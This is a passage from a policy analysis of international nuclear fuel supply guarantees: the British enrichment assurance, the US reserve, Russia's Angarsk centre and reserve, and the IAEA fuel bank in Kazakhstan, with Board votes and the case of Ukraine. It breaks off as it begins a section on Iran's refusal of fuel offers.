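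The conditions Britain suggested were that:

- the customer cannot obtain enrichment on the normal market, for reasons that are neither commercial nor related to proliferation;
- it complies fully with its IAEA inspection agreement, has the Additional Protocol in force, and the IAEA has concluded that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use;
- it uses the uranium for peaceful purposes and does not pass it on;
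- it protects the uranium to international standards.

The British scheme has no stockpile behind it, so it guarantees no fixed quantity. It covers enrichment at existing plants, so it is cheap to run, but the customer depends on those plants having capacity. Its main improvement on the Tarapur agreement is the outside judge, although India would have failed the British conditions because it refused full inspection. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the scheme in 2011, and the agency later listed it among the established supply mechanisms, alongside the Russian reserve.

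### The American Assured Fuel Supply

The American reserve, by contrast, is a physical stock of uranium controlled by one government. In 2005 Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman set aside 17.4 tonnes of surplus HEU for dilution into reactor-grade material. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2012) estimated that this would yield about 290 tonnes of LEU. The contractor would sell some of it to cover its costs, leaving about 230 tonnes, or roughly six reloads for an average 1,000 MW reactor. A plant in Erwin, Tennessee, began the dilution in December 2009 and was expected to finish by the end of 2012.

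The US government took six years to explain how buyers could get the fuel, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials noted in *United States announces details of the American Assured Fuel Supply* (2011). In August 2011 the Department of Energy (2011) opened the reserve to American buyers and to foreign buyers supplied through American companies. The department published the application requirements more than two years later (Department of Energy 2013). A buyer must show that it needs the fuel and has exhausted all other market options, and it pays the market price. A committee chaired by an office of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons and non-proliferation agency, decides who is eligible, according to World Nuclear News' *US makes nuclear fuel reserve available*.

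The uranium is subject to the usual American rules on permanent inspection and consent to reprocessing. The customer also needs American consent to enrich it further, and Washington can demand its return if a state without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device. The reserve could therefore help a foreign utility that had lost a Russian or European supplier, but it offers little protection against an American cut-off. Gregory Schulte, the US ambassador to the IAEA, conceded that national control would reassure some countries but perhaps not others.

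The department has also kept the reserve separate from ordinary supply. The Department of Energy (2024) did not count the reserve as an alternative source when it set out how American buyers could get waivers from a new ban on Russian uranium. Buyers could qualify even though the government had LEU in storage.

### Objections and replies

Many of the countries that suppliers hoped to win over were indifferent or suspicious. Their strongest objection was that the proposals would treat countries unequally. The NPT already allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being, and a ban on new enrichment plants would have given another privilege to the countries that already had them. Members without plants would have lost part of a right that Article IV gives to all parties, while the nuclear-weapon states had made little progress on the disarmament they had promised in return. ElBaradei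 replied that multilateral supply mechanisms were not meant to divide countries into suppliers and recipients. This fairly described his own plan, which applied to all countries, but not Bush's.

South Africa's minerals and energy minister, Buyelwa Sonjica, warned against "another kind of cartel" that would shut out states even if they fully complied with inspections. Her suspicion was reasonable, because the companies offering guarantees would also have benefited from fewer competitors. A country with one or two reactors would have lost little money by agreeing not to enrich uranium, but it would have given up the chance to enter the industry later.

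UNIDIR criticised the suppliers for not consulting their customers. According to the Arms Control Association, a European diplomat had presented the six-country paper as a way to start a discussion with potential recipients, but the suppliers had already drafted the conditions. Japan, which then enriched only for its own use, took up the complaints in its *IAEA Standby Arrangements System for the Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2006). The proposal would have let any IAEA member in good standing register what it could supply, from natural uranium to finished fuel, and the agency would have used the list to head off shortages. This removed the fixed division between suppliers and customers, but it could also have encouraged more countries to enrich uranium.

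Other objections concerned the terms. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, yet several schemes made it a condition of supply. Customers also had reason to doubt that the IAEA's Board would judge requests fairly. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy head of the agency, expected that an influential member that had refused a country fuel would also try to stop the IAEA from supplying that country. He wanted the Board to write the rules in advance and the agency's staff to apply them. In November 2009 the Board gave the Director General authority to apply such rules to the Russian reserve, though eight members voted against the plan and three abstained, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*.

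It was also unclear whether customers needed fuel assurances. The six governments wrote that the commercial market was "functioning well", and political interruptions had been rare. Glaser argued in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2009) that assurances addressed a problem customers did not face. Supporters answered that a few states controlled nearly all enrichment and that a backup is meant for rare events. These are good reasons to have a reserve, but a reserve might not change many countries' plans, because a country that is not worried about its supply has little to gain from insurance.

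### How the renunciation condition disappeared

In 2004 Bush asked states to "renounce" enrichment. The reserve that the United States offered in September 2005 was for states that "forego" enrichment and reprocessing, and the partnership of February 2006 also began with a commitment to forgo them, according to the IAEA's bulletin. The World Nuclear Association's plan had a similar condition, although the Congressional Research Service calls Bush's proposal the only one to demand explicit renunciation.

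The six-country concept of June 2006 was looser. It was for states that had "chosen" to buy on the international market and not to pursue sensitive activities, so a recipient could not have an enrichment programme but did not have to promise never to start one. In September a German official described the aim as getting countries "to refrain from developing" such capabilities, according to Energy Daily. In November the National Nuclear Security Administration (2006) also used "refrain" to describe American policy. A country that only refrains from enrichment can start later without breaking any agreement.

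At an IAEA meeting on fuel assurances that September, the chairman, Charles Curtis, went further, saying that a country using such a mechanism would not have to "forfeit, or in any way abridge" its Article IV rights. A year later the United States dropped the condition from its own partnership. The principles that sixteen other countries signed in September 2007 described the aim as "a viable alternative to acquisition of sensitive fuel cycle technologies" and left members' rights intact. The United States instead offered bilateral deals, with help in finance, infrastructure and training for countries that stated that they intended to rely on the market. When the Board approved the Russian reserve in 2009, it said in its resolution that the right to develop nuclear energy would "in no way be affected". The IAEA made the same point about its own bank, which leaves members free to build fuel-cycle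 plants.

Suppliers had practical reasons to drop the demand that recipients renounce enrichment. An IAEA guarantee needed approval from the agency's Board of Governors, and the states that objected to the demand had seats on it. A supply scheme also could not take away a state's right under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Suppliers were now offering backup fuel without a binding promise in return, and could only hope that customers would decide against enrichment. UNIDIR still saw a benefit, because a government with assured fuel would find it harder to justify a national enrichment plant, and other countries would be more alert to its intentions if it built one anyway. This could help expose a suspect programme but would not stop it.

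The six-country concept's eligibility conditions were also a problem, because states that met all of them could already buy all the fuel they wanted. UNIDIR suggested relaxing the conditions to attract "less 'virtuous' countries", whose enrichment plans worried suppliers most. But suppliers would then have had to guarantee fuel to governments they distrusted, without those governments promising not to enrich.

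## Russia's enrichment centre and fuel reserve at Angarsk

Russia was the first supplier to put any of these schemes into practice, and it based two of them in the Siberian city of Angarsk. The International Uranium Enrichment Centre, founded in 2007, is a company in which other countries buy shares that give them a right to enrichment. The Centre also stores the guaranteed reserve, a separate stock of 120 tonnes of LEU hexafluoride that Russia filled in 2010. Any IAEA member that meets the conditions can ask for this material, whether or not it owns shares in the Centre.

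### What a share in the Centre buys

President Vladimir Putin proposed a network of international fuel-cycle centres in January 2006, and Russia and Kazakhstan signed the agreement for the first in May 2007. The centre is a joint-stock company under Russian law with capital of 26 million roubles, then about $1 million. Kazakhstan paid 2.6 million roubles for 10%. Ukraine paid the same in October 2010, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). Armenia joined in 2009 and was due to receive another 10%. Russia planned to keep at least 50% plus one share.

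The Centre reserves enrichment capacity at a neighbouring Russian plant, the Angarsk Electrolysis Chemical Complex, and has no centrifuges of its own. In a 2011 study for UNIDIR, the Russian analyst Anton Khlopkov put the reserved capacity at 600,000 SWU a year, out of the plant's 2.6 million. A country could buy a stake for about $100,000. Shareholders can claim enrichment in proportion to their stakes, so 10% carries a right to 60,000 SWU a year, and they can ask for more if other members leave their quotas unused. They also receive dividends and a say in running the company. But they pay market prices for the enrichment and may not resell the uranium on the open market.

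How useful a quota of 60,000 SWU a year was depended on the size of the country's nuclear programme. It would cover about all that Armenia needs for its one reactor of roughly 400 MW. Ukraine has 15 reactors and needs about 2 million SWU a year, so its quota covered 3%. Kazakhstan had no power reactors to fuel.

Shareholders in the Centre risked far less money than Eurodif's partners had, but they own no part of an enrichment plant. Khlopkov, who sat on an advisory board to Russia's Security Council and generally favoured the project, considered the lack of ownership its most serious shortcoming. The founders intended to let the Centre buy up to 25% of the Angarsk plant later.

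Under the founding agreement, Russia may not transfer enrichment technology, equipment or designs to the Centre, its shareholders or their governments. Russian staff run the cascades, and representatives of the foreign shareholders can enter the site only as Russian law allows. The foreign shareholders therefore have no technical role like the one that gave A. Q. Khan access to Urenco's designs.

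### The missing promise not to enrich

The draft agreement limited membership to countries that "do not have uranium enrichment facilities on their territory". Russia dropped this condition shortly before the signing, after several governments told the IAEA that they would not give up the right to enrich. These governments included Kazakhstan, the Centre's co-founder, and Ukraine, which later bought a stake. The final text instead gives priority for the Centre's services to countries that are not developing enrichment.

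Russia might therefore have lost two of its three partners under the stricter version. The effect of the looser one is harder to judge. None of the three has built an enrichment plant, but Ukraine had shown little interest in one. When it tried to set up its own fuel-cycle industry in the 1990s, it left out enrichment, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Ukraine*.

Kazakhstan wanted a part in enrichment, and its state company Kazatomprom owned half of another joint venture with Russia, the similarly named Uranium Enrichment Center, which relied on a Russian plant in Novouralsk. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported in *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020) that Kazatomprom had sold all but one of its shares to Russia's TVEL. Kazatomprom stayed in the international centre.

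### How a country would get fuel from the reserve

Russia offered the reserve to the IAEA in June 2007, and they signed an agreement on 29 March 2010. The reserve is uranium hexafluoride containing about 81 tonnes of uranium, enough to fill the core of a 1,000 MW reactor twice or refuel it normally for about four years. At least a third of the hexafluoride is enriched to 4.95%, and the rest to between 2% and 4.95%.

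To draw on the reserve, a country applies to the IAEA's Director General and must show that its supply of LEU for power reactors has failed for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. The agency accepts the claim if the evidence appears to support it and no clear information contradicts it. A country without nuclear weapons must have all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA inspection. The agency's most recent inspection report must have found no diversion of declared material, and the Board of Governors must not be considering any inspection problem in that country.

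These conditions are looser than the British ones because they do not require the Additional Protocol. They still excluded Iran, which Russia was trying to supply by other means, because the Board had found that Iran had violated its inspection agreement. Harvey, in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, also thought a fuel reserve was unlikely to persuade Iran to scrap its enrichment plants.

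Before delivery, the country signs an agreement with the IAEA to use the uranium only to produce energy in power plants and to protect it to international standards. It also needs the agency's permission to re-export the uranium, enrich it further or reprocess the spent fuel. In American supply agreements, the US government grants or refuses this permission.

The Director General can then order the delivery without asking the Board or Russia. This partly addresses Pellaud's worry about the Board's fairness, but the Board could still make a country ineligible by taking up an inspection complaint against it.

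Once Russia receives the order, it must issue the transport and export licences in good time. The Centre sends the uranium from Angarsk to the port of St Petersburg, where ownership passes to the IAEA and then immediately to the customer. The agency insisted on a handover at the port so that it would not be liable for an accident in transit across Russia.

Russia paid for the uranium, worth about $250 million when the agreement was signed, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Signed to Set Up a Low Enriched Uranium Reserve*. By December it was worth more than $300 million. The storage building cost about $1 million, and Russia also pays for maintenance and inspections, which Khlopkov estimated at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The customer pays the average spot price for the month before its request. According to Horner, the customer pays the IAEA in advance, and the agency then pays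 Russia, which uses the money to refill the reserve. The price has no cap, so a country that lost its supplier during a general shortage would pay the higher spot price.

### The vote of 27 November 2009

The Board of Governors normally decides by consensus, but it had failed to agree on the Russian plan in June 2009. In November Russia asked for a vote and won it by 23 to 8, with three abstentions. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *IAEA approves Russian fuel bank proposal* lists the opponents as Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela. India, Kenya and Turkey abstained, and Azerbaijan was absent. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Ukraine, had proposed the resolution with Russia.

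A diplomat in Vienna told Horner that the countries that withheld support feared the arrangement could "erode their Article 4 rights". Nothing in the agreement does this, since a customer can build an enrichment plant and still draw on the reserve. The opponents worried about what might follow. In May 2009 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly African, Asian and Latin American countries, had rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear activities because of their "alleged 'sensitivity'". Harvey thought these countries had judged the supporters' motives correctly.

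Article IV does not explain every vote against the plan, since Pakistan is outside the NPT and has no rights under it to lose. Brazil and Pakistan already enriched uranium, and Argentina and South Africa had expressed interest in doing so. All four had an existing or prospective industry to protect, and a reserve for countries without enrichment offered them little.

### Ukraine's share after 2014 and 2022

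The Centre made its first commercial delivery for Ukraine in November 2012. A Ukrainian state company apparently sold natural uranium to the Centre, which had it enriched in Russian plants and sold the enriched uranium to TVEL. TVEL made the fuel assemblies and delivered them to Energoatom, Ukraine's nuclear operator. Owning a share in the Centre did not make Ukraine less dependent on Russia, because Russian companies carried out every step after mining.

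Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. Within weeks, Ukraine extended a contract with the American company Westinghouse, which makes fuel in Sweden for Russian-designed reactors. In 2015 Ukraine signed an agreement with the French company Areva for enriched uranium. But Russian deliveries continued, as the table of Energoatom's fuel spending shows. The table uses World Nuclear Association figures, in millions of dollars, and counts all fuel not from Westinghouse as Russian.

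| Year | Russian fuel | Westinghouse fuel | Westinghouse share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 601 | 0 | 0% |
| 2014 | 588 | 39 | 6% |
| 2015 | 612 | 32 | 5% |
| 2016 | 387 | 162 | 30% |
| 2017 | 369 | 164 | 31% |

In December 2018 Ukraine's Energoatom agreed to keep buying Russian fuel for eight reactors until 2025. Ukraine was slow to change suppliers partly because of the fuel assemblies. It loaded its first six Westinghouse test assemblies in 2005, and a dispute followed over whether manufacturing defects or loading errors had caused problems with later batches. No Ukrainian reactor ran entirely on Westinghouse fuel until July 2018, and a guaranteed enrichment quota did not shorten those 13 years.

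Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 ended the relationship. In March Russian forces occupied the Zaporizhzhia plant, which has six of Ukraine's reactors. In June Westinghouse agreed to make all of Ukraine's fuel. In August the Ukrainian government ended its 1993 nuclear cooperation agreement with Russia, according to LB.ua's *Ukraine terminates agreement on nuclear cooperation with Russia* (2022). In February 2023 Ukraine imposed sanctions on the Centre, in which it had bought a 10% stake. The sanctions run until 2073, according to BlackSeaNews' *AO Mezhdunarodnyy Tsentr po Obogashcheniyu Urana (International Uranium Enrichment Centre JSC)*. It is unclear whether Ukraine still formally owns the shares, but it can hardly use them while the sanctions last.

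Ukraine replaced Russian supplies through ordinary contracts and help from friendly governments. The Canadian company Cameco agreed to supply natural uranium hexafluoride from 2024 to 2035, and Urenco provides enrichment. Energoatom says it no longer uses any Russian nuclear materials or services. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reports that in June 2026 the British government confirmed a £210 million loan guarantee for two years of enriched uranium from Urenco.

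The Centre's designers had planned for a customer whose supplier stopped selling. Russia was willing to go on selling to Ukraine, but Ukraine left because it could not depend on a country that was invading it.

### A guarantor that is party to the conflict

There is no sign that any country has used the reserve. The IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* describes it as available since February 2011 and mentions no deliveries. When the Board approved the plan, diplomats expected shipments to be rare, if they happened at all. Without a delivery, nobody has tested whether Russia would release the uranium against its own interests. The lack of deliveries does not show that the guarantee is worthless, since few countries have lost their fuel supply for political reasons.

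Russia's ambassador to the IAEA, Grigory Berdennikov, said in 2009 that "no one can interfere" with the Director General's decision to supply fuel. That is largely true of the decision, but Russia could interfere with the delivery, because it owns the uranium until it reaches the port, controls the storage site and the route, and issues the export licence. IAEA inspectors can check that the uranium is still in Angarsk, but they cannot move it.

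If Russia refuses to deliver, the agreement provides only for consultations between Russia and the IAEA. Either side can end the agreement on one year's notice. Russia's obligation is still firmer than the six governments' 2006 promise to "endeavor to allow" exports, because Russia has agreed in advance to grant the export licence. But it made this commitment to the IAEA, so a customer left without fuel would have to rely on the agency to pursue the matter.

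The reserve would be of little help to a country in conflict with Russia, such as Ukraine. Even if the country met every condition in the agreement, it would have to ask its enemy for fuel. Ukraine has also sanctioned Rosatom, the state corporation that carries out the agreement for Russia, partly for trying to connect the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant to the Russian grid, according to Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council.

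Russia also limited exports of enriched uranium to American buyers in November 2024, six months after the United States passed its ban on Russian enriched uranium, though it still allowed for individual licences. The restriction applied to commercial sales and did not breach the reserve agreement. But it showed that Moscow was willing to use export licences to retaliate, and a delivery from the reserve needs the same kind of licence.

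Russia has reasons to honour the guarantee. Rosatom reported orders for nuclear plants abroad worth $140 billion in 2021, and its customers, who expect decades of fuel, would all notice if Russia refused an IAEA request. Russia also kept supplying Ukraine for years after 2014, despite the conflict between them. If a Western government cut off a country that was on good terms with Moscow, Russia would probably be glad to deliver.

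The reserve is therefore most useful to countries that fear a cut-off by a supplier other than Russia. The American reserve has the same limitation for countries that fear a cut-off by the United States, and a country that distrusts both governments can rely on neither. Russia is also the largest enricher, so a political dispute involving Russia could interrupt more fuel than any other, and Russia would then hold the emergency stock for a shortage it had caused. The IAEA avoided part of this problem with its own bank because it owns the uranium and keeps it in Kazakhstan, which does not sell enrichment.

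## The IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's own fuel bank began with a private donation. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation co-chaired by former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner, offered the agency $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards a stock of LEU that the IAEA would own. NTI required IAEA members to give another $100 million and the Board of Governors to approve the plan. It allowed two years and then granted three one-year extensions, as Horner reported in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*.

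Kuwait's pledge in March 2009 brought the members' share to $100 million. The table shows the contributions listed in *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان.. هل يصبح المحطة الختامية لليورانيوم الإيراني؟*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

| Donor | Contribution, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| NTI (Buffett's money) | 50 |
| United States | 49.54 |
| European Union | about 32 |
| Kuwait | 10 |
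| United Arab Emirates | 10 |
| Norway | 5 |
| Kazakhstan | 0.4 |

These sums come to about $157 million, though the exact figure depends on the exchange rate because the EU gave 25 million euros. The IAEA uses the round figure of $150 million. In January 2010 its staff expected this to cover the purchase and delivery of 60 to 80 tonnes of LEU. The agency eventually bought 90 tonnes, and the donations should also cover running costs until 2036, according to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*.

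### The vote of 3 December 2010

The Board approved the bank a year after it approved the Russian reserve at Angarsk. This time 28 countries voted in favour and none against. Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan was absent.

Opinion changed less than the result suggests, since none of the eight countries that had voted against the Russian reserve voted for the IAEA bank. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela moved from opposing to abstaining. Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board, whose membership rotates. India and Kenya, which had abstained in 2009, voted in favour. A European diplomat told Horner that the new members had made the Board more favourable. The diplomat also said that the United States had lobbied hard and had learned from the Russian vote, when some countries felt they had too little time to consider the plan.

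India said it wanted to take part in such schemes as a supplier. It could not have been a customer, because the bank serves only countries that accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities, and India had opened only some of its plants to inspection. An American official said the stock was too small for India and the bank was meant for countries whose nuclear programmes were "just starting out".

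### A guarantee with no promise in return

Under the plan that the Board approved, a country can receive fuel without "giving up the right to establish or further develop a national fuel cycle". It could draw on the bank while building, running or expanding its own enrichment plant.

Several donors nevertheless paid for the bank in the hope of limiting enrichment. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2016/2001* (2016) states that the EU's purpose was to reduce the proliferation risks from the spread of "sensitive" fuel-cycle technologies. The American official told Horner that non-proliferation came first for the United States, while other supporters saw the bank as an insurance policy. Some IAEA members objected even to the word "sensitive". The agency's staff replied that the Board had used the term for enrichment and reprocessing in its rules on technical cooperation.

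In *From Theory to Reality*, Harvey defended the bank's loose terms. He argued that the bank was meant to let countries rely on the fuel market, so its supporters had no reason to antagonise the countries they hoped to attract. He also argued that easier conditions would bring in more countries that might then decide not to enrich. This is a fair argument for countries that worry only about losing their fuel supply. But he accepted that the bank would not restrain a government that wanted enrichment for prestige or to keep open the option of making weapons.

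### Why the uranium is in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan was the only country that had declared an interest in hosting the bank when the Board voted, and it made a formal offer in July 2011. The IAEA's staff preferred a host with good transport links and a plant that already handled LEU. Kazakhstan had such a plant, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Öskemen, in the east of the country, which has worked with uranium hexafluoride for 60 years. Its transport links were weaker, because it is landlocked and the nearest seaport, St Petersburg, is several thousand kilometres away by rail.

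The two sides then negotiated for almost three and a half years. Rauf (2015), who had coordinated the IAEA's work on the bank until 2012, blamed the length of the talks on the agency's demands and the inexperience of both sides. They signed the host agreement on 27 August 2015, and it took effect in January 2017. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) contains the full text.

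Under this agreement, the IAEA owns and controls the uranium. Kazakh authorities may not search, seize or expropriate it, and their export bans do not apply to it. At Angarsk, by contrast, Russia owns the stock and has to license each export. Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and security, while the Ulba plant runs the storage facility. The IAEA pays for the uranium and its transport, plus a rent of one euro a year. Kazakhstan pays for electricity, heating and staff.

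The agreement runs for ten years and renews automatically unless one side gives notice at least a year before the term ends. The first term ends in January 2027, so the deadline for that notice passed in January 2026. Before the end of a term, either side can leave only with the other's consent, or a year after giving notice of a serious breach. Three arbitrators settle disputes, and if one side refuses to choose its arbitrator, the President of the International Court of Justice can choose one. By contrast, Russia can leave the Angarsk agreement on a year's notice without citing a breach.

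Moving uranium to and from the bank required separate agreements with neighbouring countries. In June 2015 Rosatom agreed to let it pass through Russia without interference, restrictions or taxes. China signed a transit agreement in April 2017. The IAEA can therefore avoid either country if relations with it break down.

### Buying uranium without conditions

The agency also had to deal with the governments whose companies would sell it uranium. A supplier government often keeps the right to approve any later transfer, a condition known in the trade as a "flag". If the bank held flagged uranium, the supplier government could stop a delivery that the IAEA had approved.

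In 2009 Director General ElBaradei said the agency would buy only uranium free of conditions that conflicted with the bank's purpose. Some supplier governments later wanted to keep their consent rights. The IAEA's staff refused, pointing out that Russia had already given the agency authority to transfer uranium from the Angarsk reserve. But the model agreement for the bank's customers still mentions the IAEA's obligations to the countries where the uranium was mined or processed. In 2012 the staff interpreted this wording as leaving the agency free to supply any eligible country.

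Rauf urged the IAEA to buy directly from governments because he thought other sellers carried greater legal and financial risks. He also complained that the staff had told the Board too little about the planned purchase and that the Board had not pressed them. The agency instead held an open tender and chose two companies, France's Orano and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom.

The bank was due to open by the end of 2014, but the first uranium arrived on 17 October 2019. Orano sent 32 cylinders by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Kazakhstan. The whole trip took more than four weeks. Kazatomprom delivered the other 28 on 10 December. Its uranium came from Kazakhstan, but a Russian plant enriched it before a train took it to Ulba. Both deliveries therefore depended on Russia, and neither tested the route through China.

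### The conditions for receiving fuel

The IAEA lists five conditions that a member state has to meet:

- exceptional circumstances affecting the availability or transfer of LEU have disrupted the supply to one of its nuclear power plants;
- it cannot get LEU on the commercial market, from another government or in any other way;
- the IAEA's most recent inspection report found no diversion of declared nuclear material in the country;
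- the Board of Governors is not considering any problem with inspections there;
- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, which opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection and covers the uranium from the bank.

The country also has to sign a supply agreement and pay the full cost of refilling the bank. It does not have to adopt the Additional Protocol. A country is ineligible while the Board is considering a problem with its inspections, and this rule kept out Iran, the country whose enrichment worried the donors most.

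In the Director General's 2009 proposal, the first condition covered disruptions "not related to technical or commercial considerations", as quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2009), which doubted that the Director General could judge the cause of a disruption or decide whether the market had failed. The final version refers to exceptional circumstances instead. This gives the Director General more discretion, since the country no longer has to prove a political motive, but it still has to show that nobody else will sell to it.

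### What would happen if a country asked

A hypothetical country has one 1,000 MWe reactor, no enrichment plant and a clean inspection record. It buys all its fuel from one foreign company, whose government cancels the export licence after a border dispute.

The country first has to try other enrichment companies and friendly governments. The IAEA's conditions do not specify how many refusals it needs or how long it has to search. In most cases another company would probably supply the country because it would want the business. The country would need the bank only if the other suppliers had nothing to sell or also refused, for example because their governments sided with the first supplier's government.

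The country then applies to the Director General, who decides whether it meets the conditions and keeps the Board informed. The Board does not vote on the request, but as with the Russian reserve, a complaint to the Board about the country's inspection record could still block it. Harvey thought this risk was small because a majority of the Board's 35 members could reject a false accusation, but even a failed complaint could cause a delay.

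If the Director General agrees, the country signs the supply agreement. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for the power plant that has lost its supply. The agency has the same consent rights as it does for uranium from Angarsk. The country must also follow the agency's rules on safety and physical protection, and the IAEA can report a breach to the UN Security Council. Rauf considered these terms stricter than any national export controls, though American supply agreements already contain much the same terms.

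The country then pays whatever it costs to replace the uranium, which could be more than it would have paid under its old contract. Rauf expected the whole stock, with cylinders and transport, to cost at least $130 million. On that estimate, refueling the reactor once, which takes a third of the stock, would cost about $43 million. The price would rise in a worldwide shortage, and the bank offers no discount or loan.

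Once the money has arrived, the Ulba plant prepares the cylinders. The IAEA has to tell Kazakhstan what it plans to export at least 90 days in advance, and the journey by train and ship could take another month, as it did for the French delivery. If the agency gave notice only after the customer had paid, the uranium would take about four months to reach a fuel plant. Rauf wrote that the customer should take ownership at Ulba, so that the IAEA would not be liable for accidents in transit. This could weaken the transit guarantee, because he describes Russia's promise as covering uranium that belongs to the IAEA.

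The country would still need a fabricator to turn the hexafluoride into fuel. Neither the bank, the Russian reserve nor the British guarantee covers this service. If the original supplier also made the assemblies, the country would have to find another fabricator with a suitable design, a change that took Ukraine 13 years.

The Ulba plant makes fuel assemblies on the same site as the bank. It can produce 440 a year, containing about 200 tonnes of uranium, and exports them to China, according to The Astana Times' *Exploring Nuclear Fuel Production* (2024). A country with a different type of reactor could not use them. Harvey suggested extending supply guarantees to fabrication, partly because this might ease the suspicion that the guarantees were only meant to stop countries from enriching uranium. The bank is most useful to a country that has lost its supply of enriched uranium but still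 has a company willing to make it into fuel assemblies.

### Ninety tonnes against world demand

The bank's 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride contain about 61 tonnes of uranium. This is enough to fill the core of a typical 1,000 MWe reactor once or to refuel it three times, which would keep it running for about three years. According to Rauf, suppliers provided more than 380 reloads in 2015. The bank therefore holds about 0.8% of annual world demand, or roughly three days' worth.

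The bank is small partly because the IAEA did not want it to distort the market. A larger stock would also have cost more than the donors had given. Its size suits a country with one or two reactors, but Ukraine's 15 reactors would use it up in about ten weeks. A country that lost its supplier just before starting its first reactor would need the entire stock for the initial core. The bank and the Russian reserve together could provide about seven reloads, or less than 2% of yearly demand.

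### Why nobody has used the bank

No country appears to have drawn on the bank. The Ulba plant said that nobody had requested the uranium since the bank became fully operational in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* (Вологодская, 2026), a Kazakh newspaper article from January 2026, put the stock at 60 cylinders and 90 tonnes, and Al Bayan gave the same amount later that year. The amount would also be the same if uranium had been withdrawn and replaced, but none of these accounts mentions a withdrawal.

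The uranium is probably available if somebody asks for it. Specialists tested 24 of the cylinders in 2023 and the other 36 in 2024, using ultrasound to avoid emptying them. According to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025), an IAEA team reviewed the bank in September 2025 and concluded that the plant had taken all the necessary safety measures. Poor maintenance of the stock does not seem to explain the lack of withdrawals.

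Supporters can argue that the bank works even if it is never used. The IAEA's staff designed it for rare use, and a government has less to gain from cutting off a customer that can get fuel elsewhere. Harvey expected the guarantees to make countries with purely peaceful programmes less afraid of a cut-off. According to Al Bayan, former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz thought governments planning to enrich uranium would have to explain why they needed an expensive plant of their own when they could get fuel from the bank.

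John Ritch, who headed the World Nuclear Association and had been the US ambassador to the IAEA, doubted that the bank solved a real problem. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010), he said nobody had explained why governments would refuse fuel to a country that kept its commitments and then supply that same country through the IAEA. The IAEA eventually bought the uranium, which partly answers his objection because it does not have to ask those governments for it. But he was right that the case is hard to imagine, since only countries with a clean record can use the bank, and they can usually find another seller.

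The history of the fuel market supports Ritch more than the bank's defenders. Political cut-offs were already rare in the decades before the bank received its uranium in 2019, so their rarity since then is weak evidence that the bank deters suppliers from cutting off fuel. To prove that the bank affected enrichment, one would need to find a government that dropped plans for an enrichment plant because of it, and no such government appears in the IAEA's accounts of the bank.

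Ukraine's experience after 2022 supports the same conclusion. It had been on the Board and voted for the bank, but after the war cut off its dealings with Russia, it found other sellers and did not need the bank's uranium. Its greatest difficulty had been finding fuel assemblies that fitted its reactors, and the bank could not have supplied them.

The bank is still inexpensive insurance that a small nuclear country could need one day, even if it has not changed anyone's plans. Spread over twenty years, $150 million comes to $7.5 million a year, about half of what the owner of one large reactor pays for enrichment. Much of the money went into uranium, which does not deteriorate and which the agency could sell.

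The bank might matter more in a general shortage. If Russian supply stopped and other companies could not replace it quickly enough, several countries might meet the IAEA's conditions at the same time. The bank could refuel only three large reactors, and the IAEA's published conditions include no rule for which country would come first.

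## Iran: repeated offers of fuel and continued enrichment

Iran has received more offers of fuel than any other country, and it has refused every one that would have ended enrichment on its soil. The offers came from European governments, Russia and the United States over more than twenty years. Some offered much more than the IAEA's fuel bank, which Iran could not have used because of its inspection record. When Iranian officials explain their refusals, they usually start with what happened to Iran's fuel after the 1979 revolution.

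### Eurodif and the Tehran research reactor

Under the Shah, Iran planned to build more than 20 power reactors. To secure fuel for them, it lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s and took a stake in Eurodif that entitled it to 10% of the French plant's output. The plant started up in 1979, just after the revolution. Iran's new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear contracts, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for its loan back. It later revived the nuclear programme and claimed its share of the uranium, but France refused to deliver any. The two governments argued about the money until a 1991 settlement brought France's repayments to about $1.6 billion, including interest. Iran remained an indirect shareholder but had no right to uranium.

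This is a weaker example of a broken promise than Iranian officials suggest, because Iran withdrew from the contract first. But it shows that a share in a foreign plant is worth little once relations with the host government collapse.

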